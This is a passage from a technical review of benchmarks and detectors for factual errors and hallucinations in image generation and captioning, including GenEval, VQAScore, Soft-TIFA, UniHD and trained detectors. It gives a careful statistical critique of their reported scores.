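| WISE | 1,000 prompts | Einstein's favourite musical instrument | Rates the image with the help of a written explanation |

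All three evaluate generators, and in each the judge gets the relevant facts from material prepared in advance. None of them measures whether a checker could have found those facts by searching.

### Textbook figures that fail the test

To build I-HallA, ten graduate students collected captions and figures from three science and two history textbooks. GPT-4o compared each figure with a DALL-E 3 image generated from the same caption and described what made the figure factual and the generated image not. The students corrected these descriptions, GPT-4o turned them into questions, and the students reviewed the questions. An image's score is the share of questions that GPT-4o answers correctly from the image.

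| Images | Science | History | All five answers right, science | All five answers right, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.398 | 0.579 | 0.077 | 0.110 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.661 | 0.666 | 0.227 | 0.133 |
| Real figures | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.517 | 0.533 |

The last row is the most informative for anyone building a checker, because it shows that GPT-4o gets about one question in seven wrong even on real figures, which are supposed to be correct. Lim and colleagues suspect noise in the questions or limits in the model's vision. The errors accumulate over five questions, much as false alarms accumulate over the claims in a caption, and nearly half of the real figures fail the stricter standard. DALL-E 3's scores of about 0.66 are therefore better compared with the real figures' 0.86 than with a perfect 1.

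The generators' scores may also be too low. For each prompt and model, the students generated ten images per person and selected the one with the most pronounced error. The published scores appear to describe these selected images, so they don't show how often an ordinary DALL-E 3 image is wrong. GPT-4o's scores did correlate at 0.95 with those of 53 people, but this comparison covered only ten images.

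### Knowing what to draw and being able to draw it

WISE helps separate two causes of factual error. One of its prompts asks for a famous flower that symbolizes wealth in China. A generator may fail because it doesn't connect the description with a peony, or because it can't draw a peony. Niu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to name the target directly ("Peony") and tested the generators again.

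With rewritten prompts, Qwen-Image's score rose from 0.62 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, FLUX.1-dev's from 0.50 to 0.73, and BAGEL's from 0.52 to 0.73. BAGEL can also reason in text before it draws, which raised its score to 0.70 with the original prompts. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in working out what the prompt refers to, which a web search or a strong language model could help with.

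In a follow-up analysis with a different judge, 60.1% of the originally difficult prompts stayed difficult after rewriting. The share was 43.2% for cultural knowledge and 85.1% for physics. Models drew a candle in outer space with an ordinary flame, and drew red rust on galvanized steel, where early corrosion should leave white deposits. Even if a prompt describes the white deposits, the generator may not be able to draw them.

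The scores themselves need some care. The judge rates consistency with the prompt (C), realism (R) and aesthetic quality (A) from 0 to 2, and the final score is

(0.7C + 0.2R + 0.1A)/2.

A beautiful, realistic picture of entirely the wrong thing scores 0.30, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the images are factually correct. Scores also depend on the judge. Qwen-Image scored 0.62 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.50 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

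Niu and colleagues added seven newer generators in the version published in 2026. DeepGen1.0 scored highest at 0.73, followed by LongCat-Image at 0.65, and Hunyuan-Image 3.0 scored 0.57. None of the tested models is a GPT or Gemini image generator, so these results provide little evidence about the leading commercial systems.

### Giving generators outside knowledge

T2I-FactualBench shows that image generators depict specific things less accurately than general ones. On prompts that name a single concept, DALL-E 3 scored 55.5 out of 100 for accuracy and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 46.2. When Huang and colleagues replaced the specific names in 100 multi-concept prompts with general ones, such as "basset hound" with "dog", Stable Diffusion 3.5's accuracy on the concepts rose from 65.0 to 85.3.

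They then supplied the missing knowledge, either as reference pictures or written descriptions. Reference pictures required variants of the generators that accept images as input. The table shows accuracy on single concepts and how often the models carried out a further instruction, such as making the dog chase a ball.

| Generator | Knowledge added | Concept accuracy | Instruction carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
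| Stable Diffusion XL → MS-Diffusion | Reference pictures | 45.8 → 84.8 | 65.8 → 50.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 → SSR-Encoder | Reference pictures | 40.5 → 71.8 | 53.9 → 22.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Written descriptions | 46.2 → 49.7 | 71.2 → 65.8 |
| Flux.1 dev | Written descriptions | 35.6 → 41.2 | 58.0 → 59.8 |

Pictures showed what a thing looks like far better than words did, but generators given pictures often ignored the rest of the prompt. Some of the gain may come from copying, since the judge scores an image by its resemblance to a reference picture.

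Reference pictures also help the checker. GPT-4o's concept scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.568 with a reference picture and 0.442 without one. This suggests a weakness in UniHD, whose searches return only text. For the Volkswagen logo, its judge was given a written description of a V and a W. A picture of the real logo would probably have been better evidence, at least if the judge could make out the logo on the generated car.

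Some newer systems search for information before generating an image. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one called ORIG. It first runs a quick search on the things in the prompt to avoid misinterpreting rare or new terms. A multimodal model then lists what information is still missing and writes separate queries for text and images. It filters the results and decides whether to search again. Finally, it adds the useful details to the prompt and sends this to the generator with the selected images.

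For the prompt "Tesla Optimus shaking hands with Unitree-G1", text can supply the two humanoid robots' heights and materials, and pictures can show what they look like. However, the filter keeps a text only if it agrees with what the system has already collected, so an outdated page found early could cause a correct one found later to be discarded.

Tian and colleagues report that ORIG substantially improved factual consistency over strong baselines. They tested it on FIG-Eval, their own set of 514 prompts with 4,093 true-or-false questions. They started with 1,132 prompts and removed those that were unclear or trivial, or that GPT, Gemini and Qwen2.5-VL could handle without retrieval. The remaining prompts are a good test of whether a system can use what it finds, but searching will probably help less on ordinary prompts. The correct answer to every question is "true", so if GPT-5, the judge,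 tends to say yes, it would inflate every system's score.

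## What changes when the output to be checked is an image?

The questions in FIG-Eval are only about things that the picture should show. UniHD and OmniHallu have the same limitation when they check generated images, because their claims come from the prompt. They can detect content that is missing or wrong, but not content that the generator added on its own.

### Content that no claim covers

Given the prompt "three white cups to the left of a green vase", a generator might draw three white cups to the left of a blue vase. It might also add a sleeping cat and a café sign with the misspelled word "COFFE".

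| In the picture | Claim from the prompt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Three cups | There are three cups | Non-hallucination |
| The cups are white | The cups are white | Non-hallucination |
| A vase | There is a vase | Non-hallucination |
| The vase is blue | The vase is green | Hallucination |
| The cups are on the left | The cups are to the left of the vase | Non-hallucination |
| A sleeping cat | None | None |
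| A sign that reads "COFFE" | None | None |

UniHD wouldn't even read the sign, because it runs its text reader only if at least one claim calls for it.

Some additions do contradict the prompt. A fourth white cup conflicts with "three" if the checker takes that to mean exactly three. If the user had written "and no animals", the cat would also contradict the prompt.

To find other additions, a checker has to start from the picture. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) mentions earlier work that gives a language model a description of the generated image to evaluate. A checker could split such a description into claims and compare each one with the prompt. "The vase is blue" would contradict the prompt, while "a cat is asleep" would be neither supported nor contradicted. The same would be true of ordinary details such as "the cups have handles" and "light comes from the right".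 The prompt doesn't indicate which additions matter, which is also a problem for Kasaei and Rohban's definition.

The description can also be wrong. The GPT-5 descriptions Saito and colleagues collected averaged 4.5 sentences. At the model's error rate of 6.5% per sentence, about 26% of the descriptions would contain at least one error if errors are independent (1 − 0.935⁴·⁵). Some of the "additions" this method found would therefore exist only in the description, and the system would need an image-to-text checker to remove them.

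A narrower approach is to ask the same questions about every image, whatever the prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on training image generators, uses four yes-or-no questions to detect visual styles that the prompt didn't request. This doesn't require a full description of the image, but it only finds additions that someone anticipated, so questions about style would miss an unrequested cat.

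### Questions generated from the prompt

The main automatic methods for checking generated images all start from the prompt, but they differ in what they do with it. TIFA (2023) has a language model turn the prompt into N questions with expected answers. A visual question-answering model then answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match:

score = (number of matching answers)/N.

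With six TIFA questions about the cups and the vase (the two objects, the count, the two colours and the position), the picture scores 5/6, or 0.83. UniHD's rule would classify the same picture as hallucinatory because one claim is false. TIFA's score better shows how much of the prompt the generator got right, but one serious error in a long prompt barely lowers it.

The questions can also lose information about which property belongs to what. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, give the example of a prompt about two people, one talking angrily on the phone and the other sitting happily. Davidsonian Scene Graph, the related method that arranges its questions in a graph, produced the question "is the someone talking angrily?", which doesn't identify the person. Splitting the caption about the red hat and the dog similarly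 lost the fact that it described one man.

### Rules for count, colour and position

GenEval, the benchmark that Ghosh and colleagues introduced, uses an object detector instead of questions. Its 553 prompts come from six templates, such as "a photo of a/an [COLOR] [OBJECT]", so the required content is known exactly. The checking works as follows:

1. Mask2Former, a detector trained on COCO's 80 object categories, finds the objects and outlines them. The confidence threshold is 0.3, or 0.9 for prompts about counts, because the detector otherwise returns too many weak boxes when an image contains several objects of one kind.
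2. For a count, the number of boxes must equal the number in the prompt.
3. For a colour, the program crops the image to the object and paints the background grey. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match, then picks the best-fitting colour from a list.
4. For a position, the program compares the centres of the two boxes. They must be a minimum distance apart, which depends on the size of the boxes.

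GenEval passes an image only if everything in the prompt is right. Its rules make failures easy to trace, but its confidence thresholds can reject a correct picture. If the prompt asks for three cups and the detector scores them 0.97, 0.94 and 0.88, GenEval counts only two because the third score is below its threshold.

Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval with five annotators per image on 1,200 images, two thirds of them generated and the rest from a web collection. GenEval agreed with annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between annotators. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and the prompt, reached 80% on the full set and 87% on those 860 images. GenEval's biggest advantage over CLIPScore was in counting, where its agreement with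 annotators was 22 points higher.

The known errors follow from the rules. If an object has holes, the background visible through them can distort its colour. Overlapping objects of the same type can merge into one box. The detector also has trouble with clip art. "A suitcase under a table" is hard to check because the suitcase's box may lie largely inside the table's.

### The probability of "yes"

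Lin and colleagues' method, VQAScore, asks only one question, which contains the entire prompt. It uses the probability that a visual question-answering model assigns to the answer "yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.").

The probability a model assigns to "yes" contains more information than its answer alone. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". A model with this bias may still assign a lower probability to "yes" when the image is wrong, so the probability can separate good images from bad ones even when the model answers "yes" to both.

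They compared the methods with human judgments on three test sets. The scores are AUROC.

| Method | Model that examines the image | DrawBench | EditBench | COCO-T2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 49.1 | 60.6 | 63.7 |
| TIFA | PaLI-17B | 73.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | LLaVA-1.5 | 78.8 | 69.0 | 76.2 |
| VQAScore | LLaVA-1.5 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 79.4 |
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5 | 85.3 | 77.0 | 85.0 |

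The best results are partly due to CLIP-FlanT5, a model the team trained for this purpose. When both methods use LLaVA-1.5, asking one question instead of many gains only 1.6 to 3.4 points.

The gain is much larger on Winoground, a test in which the checker must match two images with two similar captions correctly in both directions. With LLaVA-1.5, VQAScore got 29.8% of these groups right, compared with 15.5% for both TIFA and Davidsonian Scene Graph. Random guessing would get 16.7% right, and people get 85.5%. Splitting a prompt therefore seems to do little harm when its parts are independent, but much more harm when its meaning depends on how they fit together.

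VQAScore, by contrast, might give the picture with the blue vase a score of 0.3 without identifying the vase as the problem. Its question also doesn't cover additions to the image, so the cat shouldn't lower the score much.

The advantage over CLIPScore is also less secure than the table suggests. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon et al., 2024) tested whether metrics ranked images correctly by their errors. TIFA, Davidsonian Scene Graph and two other methods based on multimodal models didn't significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on hard cases where the errors arose naturally during generation.

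### GenEval's growing gap from human judgment

Developers of many later major image generators used GenEval to report progress. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether GenEval's scores still matched human judgment. They generated images from all 553 GenEval prompts with eight models and collected three human judgments of each image. Including images from more detailed rewrites of the prompts, they collected 23,226 annotations.

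The table shows the results for the original prompts. The last column is a calculation that the next paragraphs explain.

| Generator | Correct according to people (%) | Correct according to GenEval (%) | Gap (points) | Gap expected from a constant 17% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
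| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| BAGEL, with reasoning | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 14.7 |

GenEval now underrates the best generators by more than the two or three points that papers typically claim as an improvement over earlier models. It also ranks them in the wrong order, placing Gemini behind Qwen-Image and BAGEL even though people rank Gemini first.

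Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to a change in the images. COCO's photographs of dining tables usually show them from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised the table that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew but labelled BAGEL's table a bench, so GenEval failed BAGEL's image.

There is a second possible cause, which would widen the gap even if the detector were no worse on new images than on old ones. Suppose GenEval always misjudges 17% of correct images and 17% of incorrect ones, in line with its original 83% agreement with people. If a share p of the images is correct, the human score exceeds GenEval's by

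0.17p − 0.17(1 − p) = 0.17(2p − 1).

When about half the images are correct, the two kinds of error nearly cancel. When almost all are correct, there are few incorrect images for GenEval to pass by mistake, so nearly all its errors lower the score. The last column, calculated with this formula, rises from −2.6 to 14.7 although the detector's accuracy stays the same.

The right error rate is uncertain, because the 17% includes disagreements with individual annotators who may have been wrong, while Kamath and colleagues used majority votes. With the 9% error rate from images on which annotators agreed unanimously, the expected gap for Gemini would be only 7.8 points. Better generators probably explain a substantial part of the trend, but not all of it. Qwen-Image and Gemini have almost the same human score but gaps of 11.0 and 17.7 points, so GenEval's accuracy must also depend on how a generator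 draws.

A GenEval failure is now weak evidence that a strong generator's image doesn't match its prompt. GenEval failed 24.6% of Gemini's images, but people rejected only 6.9%, so they accepted at least 72% of the images it failed [(24.6 − 6.9)/24.6]. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling image generation, reports a similar result. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged that 190 (83.7%) met the prompt. This audit used a model instead of people, and because it covered only the failures, it can't show how many bad images GenEval passed.

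With rewritten prompts, people judged 94.8% to 96.7% of the images from FLUX.1-dev, BAGEL, Qwen-Image and Gemini to be correct, which leaves little room to compare the best generators. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which presents an image generator, still reports GenEval scores for continuity but no longer uses them as a main evaluation.

### GenEval 2 and the return of separate questions

Kamath and colleagues' replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts built from 40 objects, half of which are not in COCO. Each prompt contains 3 to 10 "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, counts or relations. People judged that the best-scoring generator, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, depicted 85.3% of the atoms correctly, but only 35.8% of its images had every atom correct.

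Soft-TIFA, the benchmark's scoring method, uses one question per atom, as TIFA does, but scores each question by the probability of the correct answer, as VQAScore does. The overall score is either the arithmetic or the geometric mean of these probabilities. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of correct atoms. The geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the whole image is correct, because one low probability lowers it sharply.

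Here are invented probabilities for the picture of the cups.

| Atom | Cups | Three | White | Vase | Green | To the left of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The arithmetic mean is 0.81 and the geometric mean is 0.65. The low value for "green" also shows where the error is, which VQAScore can't do.

With the model Qwen3-VL answering the questions, the geometric version had an AUROC of 94.5% against human judgments, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. These scores are much higher than TIFA's 68% to 73% in Lin and colleagues' tests, but the prompts and images also differed, so the stronger answering model may explain only part of the difference.

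A high AUROC doesn't mean that the score estimates the share of images that are correct. Soft-TIFA gave Gemini's images an average of 44.6, whereas people judged 31.0% of them fully correct. The average is higher because an image that a person counts as 0 can still add to it, as the blue vase does by contributing 0.65.

Replacing the object detector with a multimodal model doesn't prevent drift either. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each model's scores matched human judgments well on images from generators older than the model, and progressively less well on images from newer ones. They measured this agreement with AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of correct images the way GenEval's gap does, so the decline is stronger evidence that new images are harder to judge, although the few errors of a good generator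 may also be subtler. Soft-TIFA's agreement with human judgments declined less. Kamath and colleagues suggest that simple questions are less sensitive to changes in the images, but they warn that Soft-TIFA could also drift over a longer period.

Soft-TIFA also benefits from using prompts made from templates, which let the program generate exactly one question per atom. Checkers rarely have this advantage in practice, because a language model has to write the questions for ordinary prompts. *WeGenBench* (2026) compared a checklist of questions with a judge that reasons step by step about how well the image matches the prompt. On pairs of images ranked by people, the checklist had an AUC of 0.73 and the reasoning judge 0.75. The choice between separate questions and one overall judgment therefore seems to matter less than whether the questions preserve the prompt's meaning.

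Researchers are also training dedicated evaluators. *DynEval* (2026) describes one that was trained on 250,000 samples without human annotations and scores both how well an image matches its prompt and the image's quality. The paper gives examples of failures in earlier methods, including GenEval's dependence on its detector and EvalMuse's trouble with negation and counting. EvalMuse is a trained evaluator that also splits prompts into parts.

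### Using UniHD to score a generator

In *Prompt-Consistency Image Generation (PCIG)*, Sun, Chu and colleagues (2024) used UniHD as the evaluator for their own image generation system. In PCIG, GPT-4 lists the objects in a prompt and their relations, then assigns each object a box on the canvas. The image generator InstanceDiffusion draws the objects in their boxes, and a separate module draws any text. For named things, the system finds pictures with a search engine and passes them to the generator.

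Sun and colleagues generated images for the 220 text-to-image prompts in MHaluBench and measured the percentage that UniHD labelled free of hallucinations. This was 89.55% for PCIG, 45.45% for DALL-E 3, and 64.09% for InstanceDiffusion with the same boxes as PCIG but no lettering module.

These numbers are pass rates under UniHD, and UniHD makes mistakes in both directions. Chen and colleagues report its accuracy on text-to-image segments, and their percentages fit 61 clean segments and 160 hallucinatory ones. That is about one segment per prompt, so a segment here is practically a whole image. UniHD with GPT-4V passed 77% of the clean ones and 9% of the hallucinatory ones. If a share q of a generator's images is correct, the expected pass rate is

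0.77q + 0.09(1 − q).

This gives q = 0.54 for DALL-E 3's 45.45% and q = 1.18 for PCIG's 89.55%. The second value is impossible because it would mean that 118% of the images were correct. Even a perfect generator should score only about 77%.

Chance could explain some of this. With only 61 clean segments, the true pass rate for correct images could be as high as 88%, but even then PCIG would have to be almost flawless, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble with small text and complex interactions. More likely, UniHD passes PCIG's images more readily than those in its own test. PCIG draws objects in separate boxes, which should make them easy for UniHD's object detector to find, and the lettering module should make text easy to read. Sun and colleagues report no human check of whether the images are as good as the score suggests.

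The score is still useful for detecting large differences between versions of one system. Without the lettering module, the pass rate on prompts that ask for text fell from 82.54% to 9.52%, which is too much to attribute to UniHD's errors. The results for factual prompts are less reliable. There are only 18 of these prompts, so every percentage should be a multiple of 5.56, but the table includes two entries of 8.33% and one of 9.99%. None of the scores penalize PCIG for adding objects that the prompt didn't request.

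### Which direction is harder to check?

The published comparisons between image-to-text and text-to-image disagree. The scores are macro-F1 for claims, except in the last row, which shows average AUROC.

| Checker | Test set | Image-to-text | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniHD with GPT-4V | MHaluBench | 81.6 | 85.8 |
| UniHD with Gemini Pro Vision | MHaluBench | 77.4 | 75.4 |
| UniHD with GPT-4.1 | OmniHallu's benchmark | 78.9 | 78.5 |
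| OmniHallu | OmniHallu's benchmark | 83.0 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5 without tools | HalDec-Bench | 77.9 | 73.2 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that text-to-image is easier to check. They argue that people write the prompts in a structured way, which leads to more uniform images, whereas photographs have cluttered backgrounds and captions vary more. But ChatGPT had added details to the prompts in MHaluBench, so they weren't entirely written by people. And if text-to-image were easier in general, Gemini should have scored higher on it too, but its score was two points lower. It caught 62% of the hallucinatory claims there, compared with 72% in image-to-text.

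The sample is also small. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 395 text-to-image claims. At that size, the 95% margin of error for UniHD's accuracy with GPT-4V is about 3.4 points, or more if errors cluster within images, so the 4.2-point advantage is not much larger than chance could produce.

Yang and colleagues found the opposite order and explain it differently. They say a checker can compare a caption directly with its source image, but for a generated image it has to assess whether the picture reflects the prompt. Their procedure doesn't clearly show this difference, because in both directions the system splits a text into claims and checks them against an image with the same detector and the same three models. The gap between the two directions is also only 1.1 points.

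The age of the models that produced the data is a better explanation. MHaluBench has images from DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, while OmniHallu's benchmark has images from DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Midjourney v6. Newer generators make fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones should be harder to detect. Consistent with this, UniHD scored 7.4 points lower on OmniHallu's benchmark than on MHaluBench for text-to-image, but only 2.8 points lower for image-to-text, with GPT-4.1 replacing GPT-4V. But the captions also came from newer models, so better image generators can't be the whole explanation.

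HalDec-Bench allows a more direct test because Saito and colleagues report results for each source model (the model that produced the caption or image). The table groups GPT-5's average scores by whether the source model is open or closed.

| Source of the output | Captions | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | 84.1 (five models) | 84.9 (one model) |
| Closed models | 67.5 (three models) | 70.3 (four models) |
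| All models | 77.9 | 73.2 |

GPT-5 did slightly better on images than on captions among both open and closed models, even though its overall average is lower on images. The reversal comes from the mix of models. Five of the eight captioning models are open, compared with one of the five image generators, and the open captioning models' errors are mostly easy to detect. GPT-5-mini and the larger Llama 4 show the same reversal. GPT-5 is also one of the three closed captioning models, but leaving out its captions lowers the caption average only to about 66, which is still above the image average.

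The captions and image prompts also differ in length and content. The prompts average 22.6 words per sentence, against 17.2 for the captions, and the instructions for writing them required details that detectors judge poorly, such as where an animal is looking. This should have made the images harder to check. A fair comparison would use captions and prompts of similar length and content, from models with similar error rates. Until someone runs one, the quality of the model that produced an output is a better guide to how hard the output is to check than whether it is a caption or an image.

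## Do external tools find more hallucinations than a strong model alone?

In early 2024, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model finds more errors with tools than from the image alone. They ran GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision on the same claims, once with UniHD's tools and once without them (self-check). UniHD scored about 2.5 to 5 points of macro-F1 higher with both models, on both image-to-text and text-to-image tasks. Some detectors trained to find hallucinations have since beaten UniHD's image-to-text scores without any tools, so tools aren't necessarily the best option.

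### The MHaluBench test set

MHaluBench has 620 items: 200 captions, 200 answers to questions about images, and 220 generated images. The captions describe photographs from COCO, and the questions, from TextVQA, are about text in photographs. Three models from 2023, mPLUG, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, wrote the captions and answers. The prompts for the generated images came from DrawBench and T2I-CompBench. ChatGPT made them more specific, and DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 generated the images.

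Three annotators with graduate-level education labelled the claims and settled uncertain cases by majority vote. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.822), so noise in the labels can't explain most of the detectors' errors.

The MHaluBench results appear to cover 1,465 image-to-text claims, 809 of them hallucinatory, and 395 text-to-image claims, 195 of them hallucinatory. These counts, like the numbers of caught hallucinations and false alarms below, are inferred from the published percentages. About half of the claims are false, a much larger share than in the output of a good current model.

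### UniHD against self-check

Chen and colleagues ran two versions of self-check, one that gives the judge only instructions and one that adds two worked examples. UniHD's prompt also contains two examples, so the second version is the fair baseline. These are the results with GPT-4V.

| Direction | Method | Macro-F1 | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text | Self-check, no examples | 75.0 | 600 of 809 | 156 of 656 |
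| | Self-check, two examples | 79.1 | 647 | 142 |
| | UniHD | 81.6 | 690 | 146 |
| Text-to-image | Self-check, no examples | 75.5 | 116 of 195 | 15 of 200 |
| | Self-check, two examples | 80.7 | 146 | 27 |
| | UniHD | 85.8 | 169 | 30 |

(The paper's prose gives 72.82 for text-to-image self-check without examples. The 75.45 in its table agrees with the F1 scores printed beside it, so the table is probably right.)

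Nearly all of the gain is in recall. On image-to-text, GPT-4V caught 43 more hallucinations with the tools and raised 4 more false alarms, so it labelled 39 more of the 1,465 claims correctly. On text-to-image, it caught 23 more hallucinations and raised 3 more false alarms, so the five-point gain there is a difference of just 20 claims.

On text-to-image claims, self-check made 76 errors and UniHD made 56. Whether that difference of 20 could be luck depends on how many errors the two methods share. If they share none, they disagree on 132 claims, and chance could easily split those 76 to 56. If they share at least 14, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. Both methods use GPT-4V, so they probably share many more than 14, and the gain is probably real. I am less sure of its size, because this test treats claims as independent, and errors may cluster within images.

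The gain looks larger for whole images. Each text-to-image segment in MHaluBench is practically a whole image, and segment-level macro-F1 rose from 73.0 with self-check to 84.2 with UniHD. The percentages are consistent with self-check catching 121 of 160 faulty segments and UniHD catching 146, each with 14 false alarms among 61 clean segments. Most of UniHD's extra flags must therefore have fallen on images in which self-check had found no errors. This is the study's best result for tools for someone who only wants to know which images to redraw.

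The worked examples also made a big difference. This table shows how many more claims the judge labelled correctly after each change.

| Judge | Direction | Adding two examples | Then adding tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Image-to-text | +61 | +39 |
| GPT-4V | Text-to-image | +18 | +20 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | Image-to-text | +167 | +39 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | Text-to-image | +56 | +13 |

In three of the four cases, adding two examples to the prompt helped more than adding an object detector, a text reader and a search engine together. Someone who compared UniHD only with a bare prompt would attribute both gains to the tools. A better prompt might also close some of the remaining gap between prompting and UniHD, since Chen and colleagues tried only zero and two examples. Part of that gap may also come from UniHD's extra attribute questions rather than the tools.

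On better captions, the tools could add more false alarms than catches. If 6.5% of claims were hallucinatory, the same share as sentences in GPT-5's descriptions, and GPT-4V kept its image-to-text error rates, self-check would catch 52 of the 65 hallucinations in 1,000 claims and raise 202 false alarms. UniHD would catch 55 and raise 208. But the estimated six extra false alarms come from a difference of four claims in the test, and the true difference could well be zero.

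### Which errors the tools help with

Chen and colleagues also compared UniHD with self-check by type of error. UniHD was clearly better at detecting hallucinations in scene text and facts, but only slightly better at detecting those in attributes.

One would expect this from the design. A text reader and a search engine give GPT-4V information it may lack, such as the exact letters on a sign or a company's nationality, but for attributes it has only its own answers to work from. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation, citing the lack of a specialised attribute tool and the weakness of self-reflection.

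The breakdown covers only claims that annotators had labelled hallucinatory, so it measures recall. A tool that made the judge flag every claim about scene text, true or false, would score well on it. False alarms barely rose overall, which limits how much of the gain could have come from indiscriminate flagging, but they could still have risen for scene text and fallen for another type.

OmniHallu has three multimodal models vote on attributes, relations and events. By contrast, its largest reported improvement was on relations, at an average of 9.2 points across images, video and audio. Yang and colleagues suggest that different models detect different parts of a relation. Voting may therefore help where there is no specialised tool, although OmniHallu also had a stronger judge than the systems it was compared with.

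### Detectors trained for the task

The main alternative to using tools is training a detector. UniHD's developers trained *HalDet-LLaVA*, a version of LLaVA-1.5, on MHaluBench's own training set in one hour on a single GPU. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 77.7 on image-to-text claims and 74.3 on text-to-image, while the 7-billion version scored 74.4 and 66.6. Both scored below GPT-4V's self-check with two examples, despite their benchmark-specific training.

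Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models via Fine-Grained AI Feedback*, got much further with a larger model and more informative labels. They built their detector in four steps:

1. A multimodal model wrote detailed descriptions of photographs from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have recorded the objects, attributes and spatial relations in each picture. It also answered questions about images from another dataset.
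2. GPT-4 checked each sentence of the descriptions against those human records, and GPT-4V checked the answers against the images.
3. Each label included the type of error, an explanation, and a severity score from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (an error that changes how a reader would understand the scene).
4. The team trained an open model, InternVL-Chat-Plus-v1.2, to reproduce the labels, using 1.2 correct sentences for every hallucinatory one.

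The resulting detector scored 85.5 on MHaluBench's image-to-text claims, almost four points above UniHD with GPT-4V. From its averages, we can estimate that it caught about 679 hallucinations and raised 81 false alarms. UniHD caught slightly more hallucinations, 690, but raised 146 false alarms. The trained detector scored higher because it rejected fewer correct claims, 12% against 22%. If errors are independent, it would wrongly flag about 41% of captions with four claims, all correct, compared with 63% for UniHD.

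Xiao and colleagues' detector uses no tools when it checks a caption, but GPT-4 had human-made records of the photographs when it labelled part of the training data, so it would be misleading to say the detector succeeded without outside evidence. Training on such evidence suits errors that recur across images, such as imagined objects on a dining table. It can't supply the result of yesterday's election, and the training labels cover only objects, attributes and relations, not scene text or facts.

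There are also reasons to doubt the size of the lead. Xiao and colleagues copied the UniHD and self-check scores from the original paper, so the comparison is with judges and prompts from early 2024. Visual Genome and COCO also share many photographs, so some of MHaluBench's photographs may have appeared in training, though with different captions.

A second test by the same team suggests that a self-check score depends on the model, prompt and test set. On MFHaluBench, which the team labelled itself, GPT-4V with two examples caught 98.7% of the hallucinatory segments, but only 59.7% of its flags were right because it flagged nearly everything. On MHaluBench's image-to-text segments, GPT-4V with two examples caught 85%, and 87% of its flags were right. The trained detector had a precision of 87.8% and a recall of 88.8% on MFHaluBench, but it is hard to know how GPT-4V would have done there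 with a prompt that made it flag less.

### ZINA and the value of a second look

ZINA, from Wada and colleagues, is another trained detector. They report 83.1 on MHaluBench's image-to-text claims, again above UniHD with GPT-4V.

That row of their results contains errors. It gives the hallucinatory and non-hallucinatory classes identical precision (84.91), recall (89.52) and F1 (87.15). If those were right, the averages would match them, but the table lists an average precision of 86.07 and an average recall of 80.28. The row's macro-F1 of 83.07 is the harmonic mean of these two averages, so it uses a different formula from UniHD's score. The table also swaps GPT-4V's claim-level and segment-level self-check scores.

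The segment-level row is more reliable because its numbers are consistent with one another. In that row, ZINA scored 85.8, compared with 81.7 for UniHD and 85.2 for Xiao and colleagues' detector. ZINA probably beats the GPT-4V version of UniHD, but the claim-level score isn't reliable enough to rank it.

ZINA's main test, VisionHall, is harder. The detector gets a human-written reference caption and has to mark the wrong words in another caption and name the type of each error. ZINA works in two steps. One model lists suspicious words, a simple program tags them in the caption, and a second model reviews each tag in context. Wada and colleagues tested the training and the second step separately with the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

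| F1 on VisionHall | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 21.3 | 35.2 |
| With training | 24.0 | 45.2 |

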